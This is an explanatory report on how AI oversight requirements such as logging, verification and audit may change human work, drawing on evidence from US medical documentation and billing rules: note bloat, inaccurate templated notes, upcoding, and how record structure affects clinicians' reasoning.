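# How oversight requirements for AI reshape the human work around it

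## What is an oversight requirement, and why compare AI with medical records?

An oversight requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that someone must record what an AI system does, check its output, or open the records and checks to later examination. The rule may come from a law, a contract or an employer. Its purpose is usually to catch errors and make someone answerable for them. Because people do the recording and checking, the rule also changes their jobs, and it may change what they can judge for themselves. Medicine has the longest experience of this kind of change. In 1995 the US government began to tie doctors' pay to what they wrote in the patient's record, and three decades of notes show how doctors write when outsiders treat their notes as evidence of their work.

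Most oversight consists of logging, verification and audit, and an ordinary shop does all three. Logging is keeping a record of what a system or person did, usually automatically and with timestamps. The shop's till, for example, records every sale and refund to the second. Verification is a person's check of an output or action before or after it takes effect, as when a supervisor looks at the goods and the receipt before approving a large refund. An audit is a later examination of records and controls against a standard, often by outsiders. At the end of the year, for example, an accountant pulls forty refunds and checks each for a record of a supervisor's approval. The same terms apply if an AI system decides the refunds instead of a shop assistant. EU law would call the shop the system's deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, as opposed to the provider that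 supplies it.

### Using AI, supervising it, and proving that one supervised it

The accountant sees the supervisor's approvals but not the inspection of the goods, so a supervisor who approves everything without looking leaves the same record as one who looks. It therefore helps to distinguish the effect of using AI, the effect of supervising it, and the effect of having to prove that one supervised it.

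A doctor whose software drafts her letters to specialists composes fewer letters herself. She may lose some of her ability to write them through lack of practice, and a trainee may never acquire it. Both are called deskilling, which could happen without any rule. Supervising the software means reading its drafts, which carries two risks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the declining attention of a person who must approve many requests in a row. Even a conscientious doctor with no paperwork would be exposed to both. To prove that she supervised the software, she must leave evidence for somebody who was not in the room, such as a signature or a sentence of reasons. Producing this evidence takes time, and she has a reason to produce it whether or not she read the draft. It may also pull her attention toward the parts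 of the check that leave a trace.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme chiefly for older people, has had to decide what counts as such evidence. Under the *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation & Management Services*, a doctor could document the review of a laboratory test by initialling and dating the report, but writing only "Old records reviewed" was not enough. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, later loosened its rules. Its *Final Policy, Payment, and Quality Provisions Changes* (2018) let doctors in office visits rely on a history that staff or the patient had already entered, as long as they indicated that they had reviewed and verified it. From 2020, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), a doctor could sign and date notes by students, nurses and other team members instead of rewriting them. A doctor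 might do the same reading under the stricter and looser rules, but the looser ones require less writing, and signing takes a second however long the reading took.

A hospital that compares its doctors before and after the arrival of AI measures all these effects together. To isolate the effect of having to prove one's work, it would need two groups with the same software and the same duty to check, only one of which had to document its checks. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that a human reviewer rejects or changes, is also hard to interpret, because it can be low when the software is good or when the reviewer has stopped reading. Seeded errors, known mistakes planted in the work to test whether reviewers catch them, can help distinguish the two. Medical records are mostly evidence about the effect of having to prove one's work, which is the main subject from here on.

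### Tacit judgment

Proof is hardest to give when work relies on tacit judgment, which is skilled assessment that a person can exercise but cannot fully put into words. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that "we can know more than we can tell", a line *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces to his book *The Tacit Dimension*. People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to list the features they used. Jha's *The Tacit-Explicit Connection* explains that, on Polanyi's account, a doctor reaches a diagnosis in much the same way, by combining clues into a whole, and is never fully conscious of the process.

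The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in the early 1970s, when he studied scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser that already worked in other laboratories. Thornton (2006) quotes his findings in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*. Nobody succeeded using only written sources, or with help from a middleman who had not built a laser. Some scientists failed even after long contact with a successful builder, and they did not know whether they had the skill until they tried.

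Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, later argued that the word "tacit" had covered several kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because someone is keeping a secret or the expert doesn't realize that the learner needs to be told. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its shared standards. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far the finished product may vary and still be acceptable. He thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that nobody can foresee how to spell out the collective kind.

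If Collins is right, a rule that makes people write down their reasons should work better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. It can bring out relational knowledge, which colleagues can then learn by reading. When the knowledge is collective, the writer can only supply a substitute for it, which is what an auditor will read.

A clinical example of tacit judgment is the family doctor's feeling that something is wrong with a child whose examination suggests nothing serious. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* behind late hospital admission covers two studies of this feeling. In one, acting on it could have caught two of six missed cases of serious illness, but with 44 false alarms. In the other, it did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection. A larger study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its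 influence on management decisions*, covered 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections in England. Clinicians who had the feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital, but after adjustment for other factors, the feeling was not associated with children coming back sicker. It was associated with signs that anyone could write down, such as pallor, wheeze and a parent's report of low energy. Tacit judgment is therefore not always good judgment, and part of it may consist of signs that the doctor could have listed if asked.

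The software example comes from the computer scientist Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). One team had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run, and another team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second team had the annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask the original team for advice. In several major cases they still proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, and they overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and could offer simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.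 Naur was reporting his own professional experience or that of people he knew, not an experiment. But the case counts against the idea that fuller records would have solved the problem, because the second team already had extensive documentation.

### How the doctor's note became evidence

Doctors' notes had a structure before 1995. *Quality of outpatient clinical notes* recounts that in 1969 the physician Lawrence Weed recommended a standard outline, which became the "SOAP" format: what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. According to *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, the main purpose of the record as recently as the 1990s was to preserve a doctor's findings and assessment for future reference.

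The visit-coding rules came next. American doctors bill for visits under "evaluation and management" codes, which for an established patient run from level 1, the cheapest, to level 5. The rules determine which level a doctor may bill, partly from what the note contains. The 1995 guidelines set grades for the history, the examination and the complexity of the decision, partly by counting. A history was "brief" if it covered one to three elements of the present illness, such as where a pain is or how long it has lasted, and "extended" if it covered four or more.

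Specialists' complaints led to a revision in 1997, which was added alongside the earlier version instead of replacing it. *E&M Services 1995 vs 1997 Guidelines* (2005), from Ohio's workers' compensation bureau, shows that the new version counted more precisely, with ten new examinations of single organ systems and numbered "bullets" for the general examination. CMS set out the consequences in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2018). Under the 1997 version, one to five documented elements of an examination supported a level 2 visit, and six or more supported level 3. Medicare then paid $45 for a level 2 office visit by an established patient, $74 for level 3 and up to $148 for level 5. A sixth element alone did not secure the level 3 payment, because such a visit had to meet the standard on two of the three graded components. Medicare's claims manual also said that "the volume of documentation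 should not be the primary influence" on the level billed. Still, a doctor who did the work but documented too little of it risked losing the higher payment.

Auditors worked from the same counts. The Hospitalist's *Brief History*, a guide for hospital doctors, explains that auditors had to score each note against both versions of the guidelines and accept whichever supported the higher level. Private insurers also used the guidelines, with their own audit protocols, and doctors told CMS that even Medicare's contractors sometimes interpreted the guidelines differently.

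In 2009 the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) introduced payments for hospitals and doctors that adopted electronic health records (EHRs), the software in which clinicians record, read and bill for care. Adoption has since reached 98.3% of hospitals, according to *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*. The software could fill in standard text and copy old text forward, so when a rule counted items, clinicians could now add them with almost no effort. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* defines note bloat as the growth of notes through repetitive or clinically unhelpful text, and says that evidence on its causes is limited.

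The loosening came in stages. In July 2018 CMS proposed a single payment for visits at levels 2 to 5, which would require only level 2 documentation. It also proposed to let doctors justify the level by their decision-making or their time alone, partly to reduce Medicare's influence on what medical records contained. The final rule that November narrowed the single payment to levels 2 to 4 and delayed it until 2021. But from 2019, doctors no longer had to re-enter information already in an established patient's record if they showed that they had reviewed it. A year after the final rule, CMS abandoned the single payment, according to SDAHO's *CMS Issues CY 2020 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2019), a notice from a South Dakota healthcare association. In January 2021 the documentation rules changed instead. According to AAFP's *Fee Schedule Summary*, doctors would take a history and examine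 the patient only as medically appropriate, and would choose the level by decision-making or by time. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* records a similar change for emergency departments in 2023, their first big one since 1995.

Payers were never the only readers of clinical notes, which is one reason to expect limited results from a billing reform. The 1995 guidelines already listed several uses for the record: planning care, communication between clinicians, claims payment, quality review, research data, and legal proof of the care provided. Each use has since brought more demands. Doctors are taught that "If it wasn't documented, it wasn't done", which *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* counts among the causes of bulky notes. *Healthcare-associated infections and conditions in the era of digital measurement* cites a 2013 analysis of one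 academic medical centre that had to report more than 120 quality measures, at a cost of about 1% of its net patient revenue.

These uses can conflict within a single line of text. A colleague taking over a patient may most need to know that the first doctor was unsure, but there is no diagnostic code for "I don't know" (Miller, Biro and colleagues, 2024, *Documenting Diagnosis*). In its 2018 reform proposal, CMS expected doctors to keep writing more than Medicare required, for clinical, legal and operational reasons.

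### Why medicine is the comparison

Other occupations keep records for outsiders, but medicine combines features that AI oversight is likely to share. The work takes skill, some of it tacit. Doctors have to keep records in practice because payment depends on them, and people who were not present audit those records. The documentation rules also reached nearly the whole profession. According to CMS, evaluation and management visits made up about 40% of allowed charges under its physician fee schedule, and nearly every specialty billed for them. Millions of notes survive from before and after rule changes with known dates, so researchers can compare what doctors wrote.

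The comparison is imperfect. Visit-coding rules set a doctor's pay, which an AI oversight requirement need not do. Doctors were also mostly documenting their own work, while an AI reviewer documents a check on a machine's work. Electronic records spread while the coding rules were in force, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in the notes came from the rules and how much from the software.

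## How did billing and record rules change what clinicians write down?

In the decade after HITECH, the median office-visit note at one large medical centre in Portland, Oregon, grew by 60%, from 401 words to 642. More than half the text in a typical note came to repeat the previous one. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports these figures from an analysis of 2,704,800 notes that 6,228 clinicians in 46 specialties wrote between 2009 and 2018. Primary care had the smallest increase in length, at 50%, and adult specialties the largest, at 84%.

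To measure repetition, the researchers compared each note with the last one that the same clinician had written about the same patient. A program lined up the two texts and calculated the note's redundancy, which is the share of its words that appeared in both texts in exactly the same order. Median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. The researchers could calculate it for only about a million notes, because many patients had no earlier note by the same clinician. Multiplying median note length by median redundancy gives a rough estimate of about 190 repeated words and 210 new ones in a typical 2009 note, and about 380 repeated words and 265 new ones in 2018. By this estimate, repetition accounted for roughly three-quarters of the growth.

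On average in 2018, clinicians typed 29% of the text in these notes and copied 15%. The other 56% came from templates, which are prepared text that the software inserts, often with the patient's medications or test results already filled in. These figures come from the software, which logged how each character entered a note in 2017 and 2018. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* cites an analysis of more than 26,000 physicians' notes in which 18% of the text was typed, 46% was copied and 35% was imported from other parts of the record. In Portland, notes with more copied or templated text were also longer.

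Note length also depended on when a clinician had joined the centre, which the researchers had not expected. After they adjusted for the year of the visit, the billing level and other factors, notes were 1.8% longer for each year later that the writer had started. At that rate, a doctor who arrived in 2018 would write notes 26% longer than those of a similar colleague who arrived in 2005, for visits in the same year. Trainees' notes were 26% longer than other clinicians', though somewhat less repetitive. It is unclear why later arrivals wrote longer notes. They may have learned to write in electronic records from the start, or taken over templates that colleagues had already filled with text. In either case, part of the growth in note length came from a change in who was writing, and a new rule might take years to undo that part.

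### Did the rules cause the growth?

The Portland data cannot show whether the rules made notes longer, because every clinician worked under the same national rules. The centre had used the same electronic record system since 2006, so a switch from paper cannot explain the growth. The visit-coding rules cannot explain it alone either, since Medicare left the counts they required unchanged throughout the decade. Fixed rules could still have led to longer notes if the software made the rules steadily easier to satisfy, or if other requirements accumulated. Notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28% longer than notes for visits billed at level 3. Doctors may have written more in order to bill more, but they also have more to write about sicker patients.

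Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, attribute much of the duplicate text in patient records to the way the software organises them. They analysed all 104 million notes that staff of the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record, whoever wrote it first. Half of the 33 billion words were duplicates, and almost half of those came from another author's notes. The duplicated share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020, but part of this rise may be an artefact, because the archive began in 2015 and its first notes had few earlier ones to match.

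Electronic records inherited the paper chart's convention that each visit gets a new document and each author writes a separate one. A clinician who wants an old fact to stay visible therefore has to copy it into the latest note. This would explain why doctors' progress notes and nurses' care plans, which staff must update at least daily, consisted mostly of duplicated text, while reports of operations and telephone calls, which describe a single event, contained much less. Steinkamp and his co-authors also warn against simply banning copying, because the information would then be scattered. A telephone note contained 42 new words on average, so a reader would have to open about a dozen to find 500 new words.

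If they are right, much of the repetition would survive even if payment did not depend on the notes. But they also list billing and legal requirements among the influences on how clinicians write. Their data come from a single American health system, so they cannot show how much copying would remain without American rules.

Epic Systems sells the Portland centre's software worldwide, so notes written in the same software can be compared under different rules. *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) describes an editorial by three physicians who had helped hospitals introduce electronic records in several countries. Doctors in Australia and Singapore were excited about the new systems, while American doctors rolled their eyes. Epic's data showed that American notes were on average four times as long as those abroad. The physicians thought the main difference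 was text for compliance and payment, which foreign notes mostly left out. In MDedge, Epic's analysts said American notes were three to four times as long. They also reported that the notes had doubled in length over nine years, more than the growth in Portland, but Epic did not explain how it had reached that estimate.

Billing rules may not account for all of the difference between American and foreign notes, because American practice also differs in broader ways. Logs from 2019 record how clinicians used Epic's software at 371 health systems, 23 of them outside the US. American clinicians spent 41 minutes a day on notes, against 31 minutes elsewhere. Ten minutes is a small difference if American notes are really four times as long, but automatic text takes little time to add, and it made up 78% of American notes and 61% of foreign ones. The gap was proportionally wider for tasks that the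 visit-coding rules do not govern. American clinicians spent more than twice as long on orders for tests and treatments, and received 34 messages a day, against 13 abroad. Clinicians abroad also relied heavily on templates and copying, even without American billing rules.

The best evidence about motives comes from Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*. A surgical care provider and a sociologist observed emergency surgery teams at a teaching hospital for about 100 hours and interviewed 15 surgeons and other clinicians. Some clinicians edited their notes carefully, while others accepted standard text and small errors to save time. When asked what caused bloated notes, both groups blamed opaque billing requirements. One surgeon said, "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Another had built the standard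 templates to try to meet all the financial and legal requirements. This surgeon called such rules arbitrary and complained that a skin examination didn't count unless it appeared as a separate system.

Clinicians also wrote to satisfy requirements that did not exist. Lee and colleagues found that some wrongly believed they had to organise their notes by body system for certain services. One surgeon doubted that notes on removing dead tissue from a wound had to state how much tissue and how deep, but the hospital's billing coders insisted, and sent messages when the details were missing. A rule's effect on the record therefore depends partly on what the staff who enforce it believe it requires. That effect can also outlast the rule. Medicare had already dropped its examination counts for office, emergency and hospital visits by the time the fieldwork ran, from September 2024 to February 2025.

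This evidence comes from one hospital, and people asked to explain their own bad notes may prefer to blame billing rather than haste. But the surgeon who built the templates was describing a specific decision, and templates supply most of the text in modern notes. Most plausibly, billing rules helped shape what went into the templates, and the software then made that text almost effortless to repeat. Nobody has measured how much of the 60% growth came from billing rules and how much from the software.

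### Does the record still match the visit?

Repeated text is a more serious problem when it is wrong. Lee and colleagues observed a case in which a patient's feeding tube had come out, but the note still showed it in place. The resident had recorded the removal in one section and copied the previous day's text into another. A surgeon at the same hospital read that a wound had been "closed with staples", knew that it had not, and left the error because there was no time to correct it.

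The billing rules made some statements especially easy to write without doing the work. One example is the review of systems, in which a doctor asks about symptoms in each part of the body, such as the heart, lungs and skin. According to ACEP Now (2016), a magazine for emergency doctors, the top level of emergency visit required a review of ten systems, but doctors who had asked about all ten could write down the relevant answers and cover the rest with "All systems negative except as noted above." Palmetto GBA's *E/M Weekly Tip* (2020), from a company that handles Medicare claims, similarly accepted "All others negative" as a complete review if the doctor had documented the pertinent systems. For the physical examination, the 1997 rules quoted by the American College of Cardiology let a doctor write "negative" or "normal" for unaffected areas. These phrases save honest doctors a lot of typing,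 but a reader can't tell from them whether the doctor actually asked or looked.

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* measured how often that happened by following nine emergency doctors, licensed but still in specialist training, through 180 patient visits at two teaching hospitals. The doctors believed the study was about how they spent their time, which made them less likely to change their behaviour. Observers ticked off each step of the physical examination as they saw it, and researchers listened to recordings to check which questions the doctors asked. If a question or a step could belong to more than one body system, the researchers counted it in the doctor's favour.

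The doctors documented a median of 14 systems in the review, but the recordings supported only five. Overall, the researchers could confirm 38.5% of the documented systems when they took "all other systems negative" literally, as a claim to have asked about all 14, and 54.2% when they counted only the systems that doctors had listed individually. For the physical examination, they could confirm 53.2% of the systems for which the note described something an observer could have seen.

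The unsupported examinations followed a pattern. The table shows how many documented examinations of each body region lacked support, grouped by the reason for the patient's visit.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
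| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When a patient came in with abdominal pain, the doctor nearly always examined the abdomen, and the note was right about that but usually wrong about the ears, nose and throat. So the doctors were doing the examinations that mattered most, and the unsupported text was mostly where it was least likely to affect treatment. But a later reader who finds a normal throat examination in such a patient's record learns almost nothing from it, because the entry would probably be there even if no one had examined the throat.

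The study included only nine doctors, all from one training programme. Three others withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. Some examinations that the observers did not see may also have taken place. Most observers were students, who could have overlooked a quick glance at a patient's throat, and senior doctors could edit the notes based on their own findings. The study also does not isolate the effect of billing. It used two hospitals partly to see whether different billing pressures would produce different levels of inaccuracy, but the doctors behaved much the same at both.

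A similar mismatch appears at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where the payment motive is probably weaker because the department runs its own clinics and pays its doctors salaries. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, recorded 49 visits to 11 of its clinicians and compared the transcripts with the notes. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the reviewers could not verify. Transcripts don't capture silent examinations, but the researchers say they counted only things they would have expected to find in a transcript. They suspect the cause is templates, which can insert false statements whether or not those statements affect payment.

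The notes also left out psychological and social concerns more often when patients raised them. When clinicians raised such a concern, 92% of notes covered it, compared with 45% when patients did. For medical problems that patients raised, the figure was 31%. Weiner and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including forgetfulness and different priorities, and warn that relying on templates might discourage clinicians from recording issues the templates don't include. They also cite an earlier study in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits. Doctors left 455 findings out of their notes and falsely documented 181.

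The notes were still easy to read. On a five-point scale, notes from the veterans' clinics scored 4.6 for internal consistency and 4.5 for comprehensibility, but 4.0 for accuracy and 3.7 for thoroughness. An auditor who had only the note could check its consistency and clarity, but not its accuracy or thoroughness.

### More diagnoses, or sicker patients?

Payment also affects which illnesses appear in the record. Medicare pays hospitals by diagnosis-related group, a category based largely on the patient's diagnosis. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that this creates financial pressure on hospitals when they choose codes. Economists have repeatedly found that hospitals change how they bill Medicare when payments for certain diagnoses rise, a practice known as upcoding.

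When hospitals record more diagnoses because doing so pays, some of the increase is better record-keeping. Suppose a hospital treats a patient with pneumonia who also has chronic kidney disease. If it used to record only the pneumonia and now adds the kidney disease, the record has become more accurate. The bill would look the same if the hospital had added kidney disease on the basis of one borderline test that nobody repeated, but the record would then be inflated.

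Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, measured the combined effect among people who get Medicare coverage through private insurers. The government pays these insurers more for sicker members, as measured by a risk score based on recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. Geruso and Layton estimate that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. Because the comparison is for the same people, the difference reflects how much gets recorded, not how ill they are. Geruso and Layton put the excess public spending in the billions of dollars.

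That estimate is strong evidence that payment changes the record, but it does not show that the extra diagnoses are false. Providers in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to record every condition, so their records probably miss real illness. Even accurate extra diagnoses can lead to overpayment, because the government sets the price of each diagnosis from the costs of traditional Medicare patients. An insurer that records more conditions in equally sick people therefore receives more money for them. Separating accurate recording from inflation would require checking the diagnoses against evidence that does not depend on the bill, such as test results.

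### What did fuller records improve?

A doctor who has never met a patient needs a written record of allergies, past illnesses and earlier test results, and prompts in a template can help colleagues remember to include them. *Effectiveness and perceptions of using templates in long-term condition reviews* covers 14 studies of templates for check-ups of patients with conditions such as asthma. In 11 of them, the templates significantly improved the recording of key measures. Where recording did not significantly improve, the researchers reported that staff were too busy to complete the templates or had not engaged with the project. In *Education Research*, a randomised study in trainee doctors' clinics, standard templates for particular disorders brought notes closer to quality standards without adding to trainees' writing time.

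The most detailed evidence on this side comes from two Dutch cancer centres. *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality* (Ebbers, Kool and colleagues, 2022) compared 144 notes written before the centres introduced structured forms with 144 written afterwards. The forms prompted doctors for set items at each stage of head and neck cancer care and left room for free text. Specialists from each centre rated the other's notes on a 100-point scale, and the average score rose from 64 to 77. The largest gain was for allergies and drug reactions, from 26 to 85. Scores for the physical examination and the plan of care did not improve significantly.

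The Dutch notes grew almost as much as the American ones. Notes of first consultations went from 442 words to 640, and follow-up notes from 87 to 133. Yet the raters found the longer notes clearer and more concise, meaning focused and free of redundancy. The new first-consultation notes were almost exactly as long as the median Portland note of 2018, so word count alone cannot identify note bloat. The Dutch forms also supplied data for quality dashboards and cancer registries, which suggests that a record can serve outsiders without becoming worse for clinicians.

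The result may be somewhat overstated. At one centre, the two sets of notes were written six years apart, so other changes could have contributed. The raters could also recognise the structured notes by their appearance, and the rating scale favoured those notes because it scored each section, including ones the forms prompted doctors to fill in. The raters never saw the consultations, so they could tell that a note now had a clear entry on allergies, but not whether the doctor had asked about them. Many of the complete-looking examinations recorded in the emergency departments would have scored well for the same reason.

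Still, templates can shorten notes. In *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation*, physicians at three hospital campuses agreed on principles for a readable note and redesigned their templates to follow them. Notes on the general medicine wards became 40% shorter on average. The doctors interviewed for *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* valued templates most for routine operations, where the prompts saved time and reminded them of details such as screw length or plate type. They found standard templates slow and ineffective for unusual procedures, and some said they could end up documenting information that nobody needed.

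## Did the rules also change how clinicians reason?

A doctor can paste "all other systems negative" into a note and think about the patient as before, so changes in notes are weak evidence of changes in reasoning. To show that billing and record rules changed how clinicians think, researchers would have to both observe that thinking without relying on notes and separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the software. The available studies do at most one of these.

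Patel, Kushniruk and colleagues (2000) came closest to observing how clinicians reason. For *Impact of a computer-based patient record system on data collection, knowledge organization*, they studied physicians at a diabetes clinic who used both paper and an early electronic record. The software had structured fields for items such as the patient's main complaint, past illnesses and possible diagnoses, which physicians could fill in while talking to the patient. The research came from Canada, where US Medicare's visit-coding rules do not apply, so it tests the effect of structured records rather than American billing rules.

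The researchers followed one physician in particular detail, comparing ten electronic records with ten paper ones matched for features such as the patient's age and type of problem. The electronic records contained more information relevant to the possible diagnoses, and more about past illnesses, which the software prompted for. The paper records better preserved the order in which the patient's problem had developed. After six months with the software, the physician saw the next five patients using only handwritten records. These resembled the electronic records more closely than the physician's old handwritten notes did.

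The change therefore persisted for five patients after the software was removed, so the software cannot simply have been rearranging what the physician typed. But this was one physician, with no colleague for comparison, who may have learned to write under certain headings without thinking differently. Five consecutive patients also can't show whether the old style would have come back within a few months.

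Patel and colleagues also filmed 20 visits with two physicians. The physician who knew the software less well tended to ask questions in the order shown on the screen. The expert user also used the screen for structure but kept to its order much less. In an earlier laboratory study with the same software, a novice who relied on the screen to guide a simulated interview elicited almost all the relevant findings, but she also collected many irrelevant ones and pursued wrong diagnoses. A more experienced user followed the screen deliberately to organise the interview.

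Patel and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that, for a few physicians, the structure of the record influenced what they asked and how they organised the answers. Their conclusion that technology has "a profound influence in shaping cognitive behavior" is broader than this evidence supports. A change in questions may improve a diagnosis, worsen it or have no effect on it.

### Prompts and questions

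A record could affect a doctor's reasoning in at least three ways. Its prompts may influence what the doctor asks, its layout may separate facts that only make sense together, and the time spent on it may leave less for other thinking.

Experiments support the first route, though for fairly simple tasks. In a 1984 trial, 61 residents (doctors in specialist training) received printed reminders generated by computer from their patients' records. They gave the suggested care 49% of the time, compared with 29% for 54 residents who received no reminders. A trial two years later found that reminders during the visit had about twice the effect of feedback messages sent afterwards. If the messages worked mainly by teaching doctors something, the delay should have mattered less. The result fits better with a brief effect on attention than with a lasting change in how the residents thought.

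Prompts can also increase an activity without improving care. *Impact of an electronic medical record on diabetes quality of care* compared two similar clinics, one of which had an electronic record with diabetes prompts and reminders. Doctors there began ordering more tests of long-term blood sugar. But patients' blood sugar improved at both clinics, with no significant difference between them two or four years later.

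Doctors can also satisfy a prompt without letting it guide them. The emergency doctors described earlier documented body systems they hadn't asked about, so the billing template had not taken over their questioning. Their inaccurate notes are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the claim that billing rules changed how doctors think.

Timing may be one reason for the difference from the diabetes clinic. The physicians there were encouraged to use the software during the interview, when a doctor can easily take the next question from the next field on the screen. Text that a doctor adds after the visit cannot affect the questions asked during it.

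### The patient's story

At a large children's hospital, researchers studied clinicians before and after the introduction of an electronic record by observing them at work, interviewing them, analysing documents and asking them to think aloud. Clinicians kept returning to what they called building the patient's story, which meant forming an overview of the patient's current condition, relevant history, emerging patterns and plan of care. They considered this vital to safe care and to their own credibility with colleagues.

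The new record separated information that clinicians needed to see together, and it limited the number and size of free-text fields. Clinicians could therefore read what colleagues had done but often not why. They took longer to build the patient's story, and staff from different professions lost some of their shared understanding of it.

A simpler case shows how layout can affect reasoning. A patient went home after a mild stroke with six prescriptions, listed by drug. A pharmacist could easily fill them from that list, but the patient had to check all six to find out what to take at dinner. When the same prescriptions were put in a table with a column for each time of day, the patient could see the answer at a glance. Similarly, a hospital record may show a worsening kidney test and a drug started the week before on separate screens, and a doctor may not connect them.

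The hospital study is good evidence of how clinicians experienced the change, because the researchers were there beforehand and didn't have to rely on memories of working on paper. Listening to clinicians think aloud also reveals more of their reasoning than reading their finished notes. But the researchers had no comparison hospital, and some of the difficulty may have arisen because clinicians were still learning the new system. The researchers also did not show that clinicians who struggled to piece together a patient's story made more wrong diagnoses.

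The advocates of electronic records did not intend this loss. The National Academies' *The Computer-Based Patient Record* (1997) called for quick access to a list of current problems and to "a trail of clinical logic". Miller and colleagues explain that, in practice, clinicians set out their reasoning mostly in free text, and that rigid lists and drop-down boxes may prevent them from telling the whole story. But important facts can be hard to find in free text during a busy visit.

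The same problem appears where American billing rules don't apply. In *Instant availability of patient records, but diminished availability of patient information*, Christensen and Grimsmo (2008) found that Norwegian family doctors could access a patient's electronic record more easily than before, but still had trouble finding information in it. The nurses interviewed in *Shift-to-Shift Information Transfer*, however, found that a shared, structured record made handovers easier and helped them quickly understand patients they had never cared for. One still wanted a "mini patient progress summary" for unfamiliar patients, which is close to what the children's hospital staff meant by a story.

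A story can also mislead, because students and even experienced physicians may ignore a fact that turns out to be crucial in order to make the others fit together. Some medical educators therefore recommend writing the history as a timeline, with dates on the left and symptoms and events on the right. This format is structured but preserves the sequence that was missing from the diabetes clinic's electronic records.

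### Time taken from other work

*Electronic Health Record Documentation Burden Crowds Out Health Information Exchange Use* (2024) provides the strongest evidence about lost time. It examines a useful but optional task, looking up a patient's records from other organisations through a health information exchange. The researchers used missed appointments, which change how much a doctor has to document that day for reasons outside the doctor's control. Simply comparing doctors who document a lot with those who document little would be misleading, because doctors with sicker patients may have both more to write and more reason to look up outside records.

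Each additional hour of documentation led primary care physicians to view outside records for a 7.1% smaller share of that day's patients. A physician who would otherwise have checked outside records for 30 of every 100 patients would check them for about 28. The design is much better than a survey of busy doctors, but a missed appointment frees the time of the visit as well as the time needed to write it up, so part of the effect may come from having a lighter day.

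UCSF's announcement, *New study shows high levels of EHR documentation burden*, extended the finding to detailed chart review and the use of decision-support tools, although the reported estimate covers only outside records. Holmgren, Adler-Milstein and Apathy were more careful in a conference abstract of the same research, *Assessing the Impact of EHR Documentation Burden on Health Information Exchange Use*, writing that crowding out "could also be true" of other valuable tasks.

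Doctors have reasons besides lack of time to skip outside records. TechTarget reports that fewer than half of clinicians regularly use outside information during visits, and that they find it hard to locate or fit into their work even when it is available. This difficulty could explain why use is low in general, but not why doctors use the same system less on days with more documentation. Still, a clumsy search probably makes a doctor who is short of time more likely to skip the search.

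The study therefore shows that documentation can displace information gathering. This can harm diagnosis without changing how doctors reason. A doctor who never sees an outside scan may still reason well from incomplete facts, and would presumably do better as soon as they had time to look.

### Writing as a way of thinking

Documentation takes time from clinical reasoning, but it may also be part of that reasoning. Frayha (2025), in *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes*, argues that handwritten notes were short by necessity, so clinicians had to decide which details mattered and distil them into an assessment and a plan. Making these choices was part of how trainees learned to approach patients. A resident who has to write one sentence explaining why a patient's chest pain is not coming from the heart may notice that the reason is weak. When the software inserts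 the examination and every laboratory result, the resident can finish a long note without deciding which details matter.

If this is right, templates should do the most harm to people who are still learning. Studies of medical expertise suggest that on familiar problems, experts tend to reason from the findings to a diagnosis, using well-organised knowledge that novices lack, while novices more often start with a guess and test it. Novices can learn from a finding that doesn't fit, because they may turn to a textbook, an earlier case or a senior colleague to explain it. A student who learns to take a history by filling in a template might record the odd finding in its proper field without looking for an explanation.

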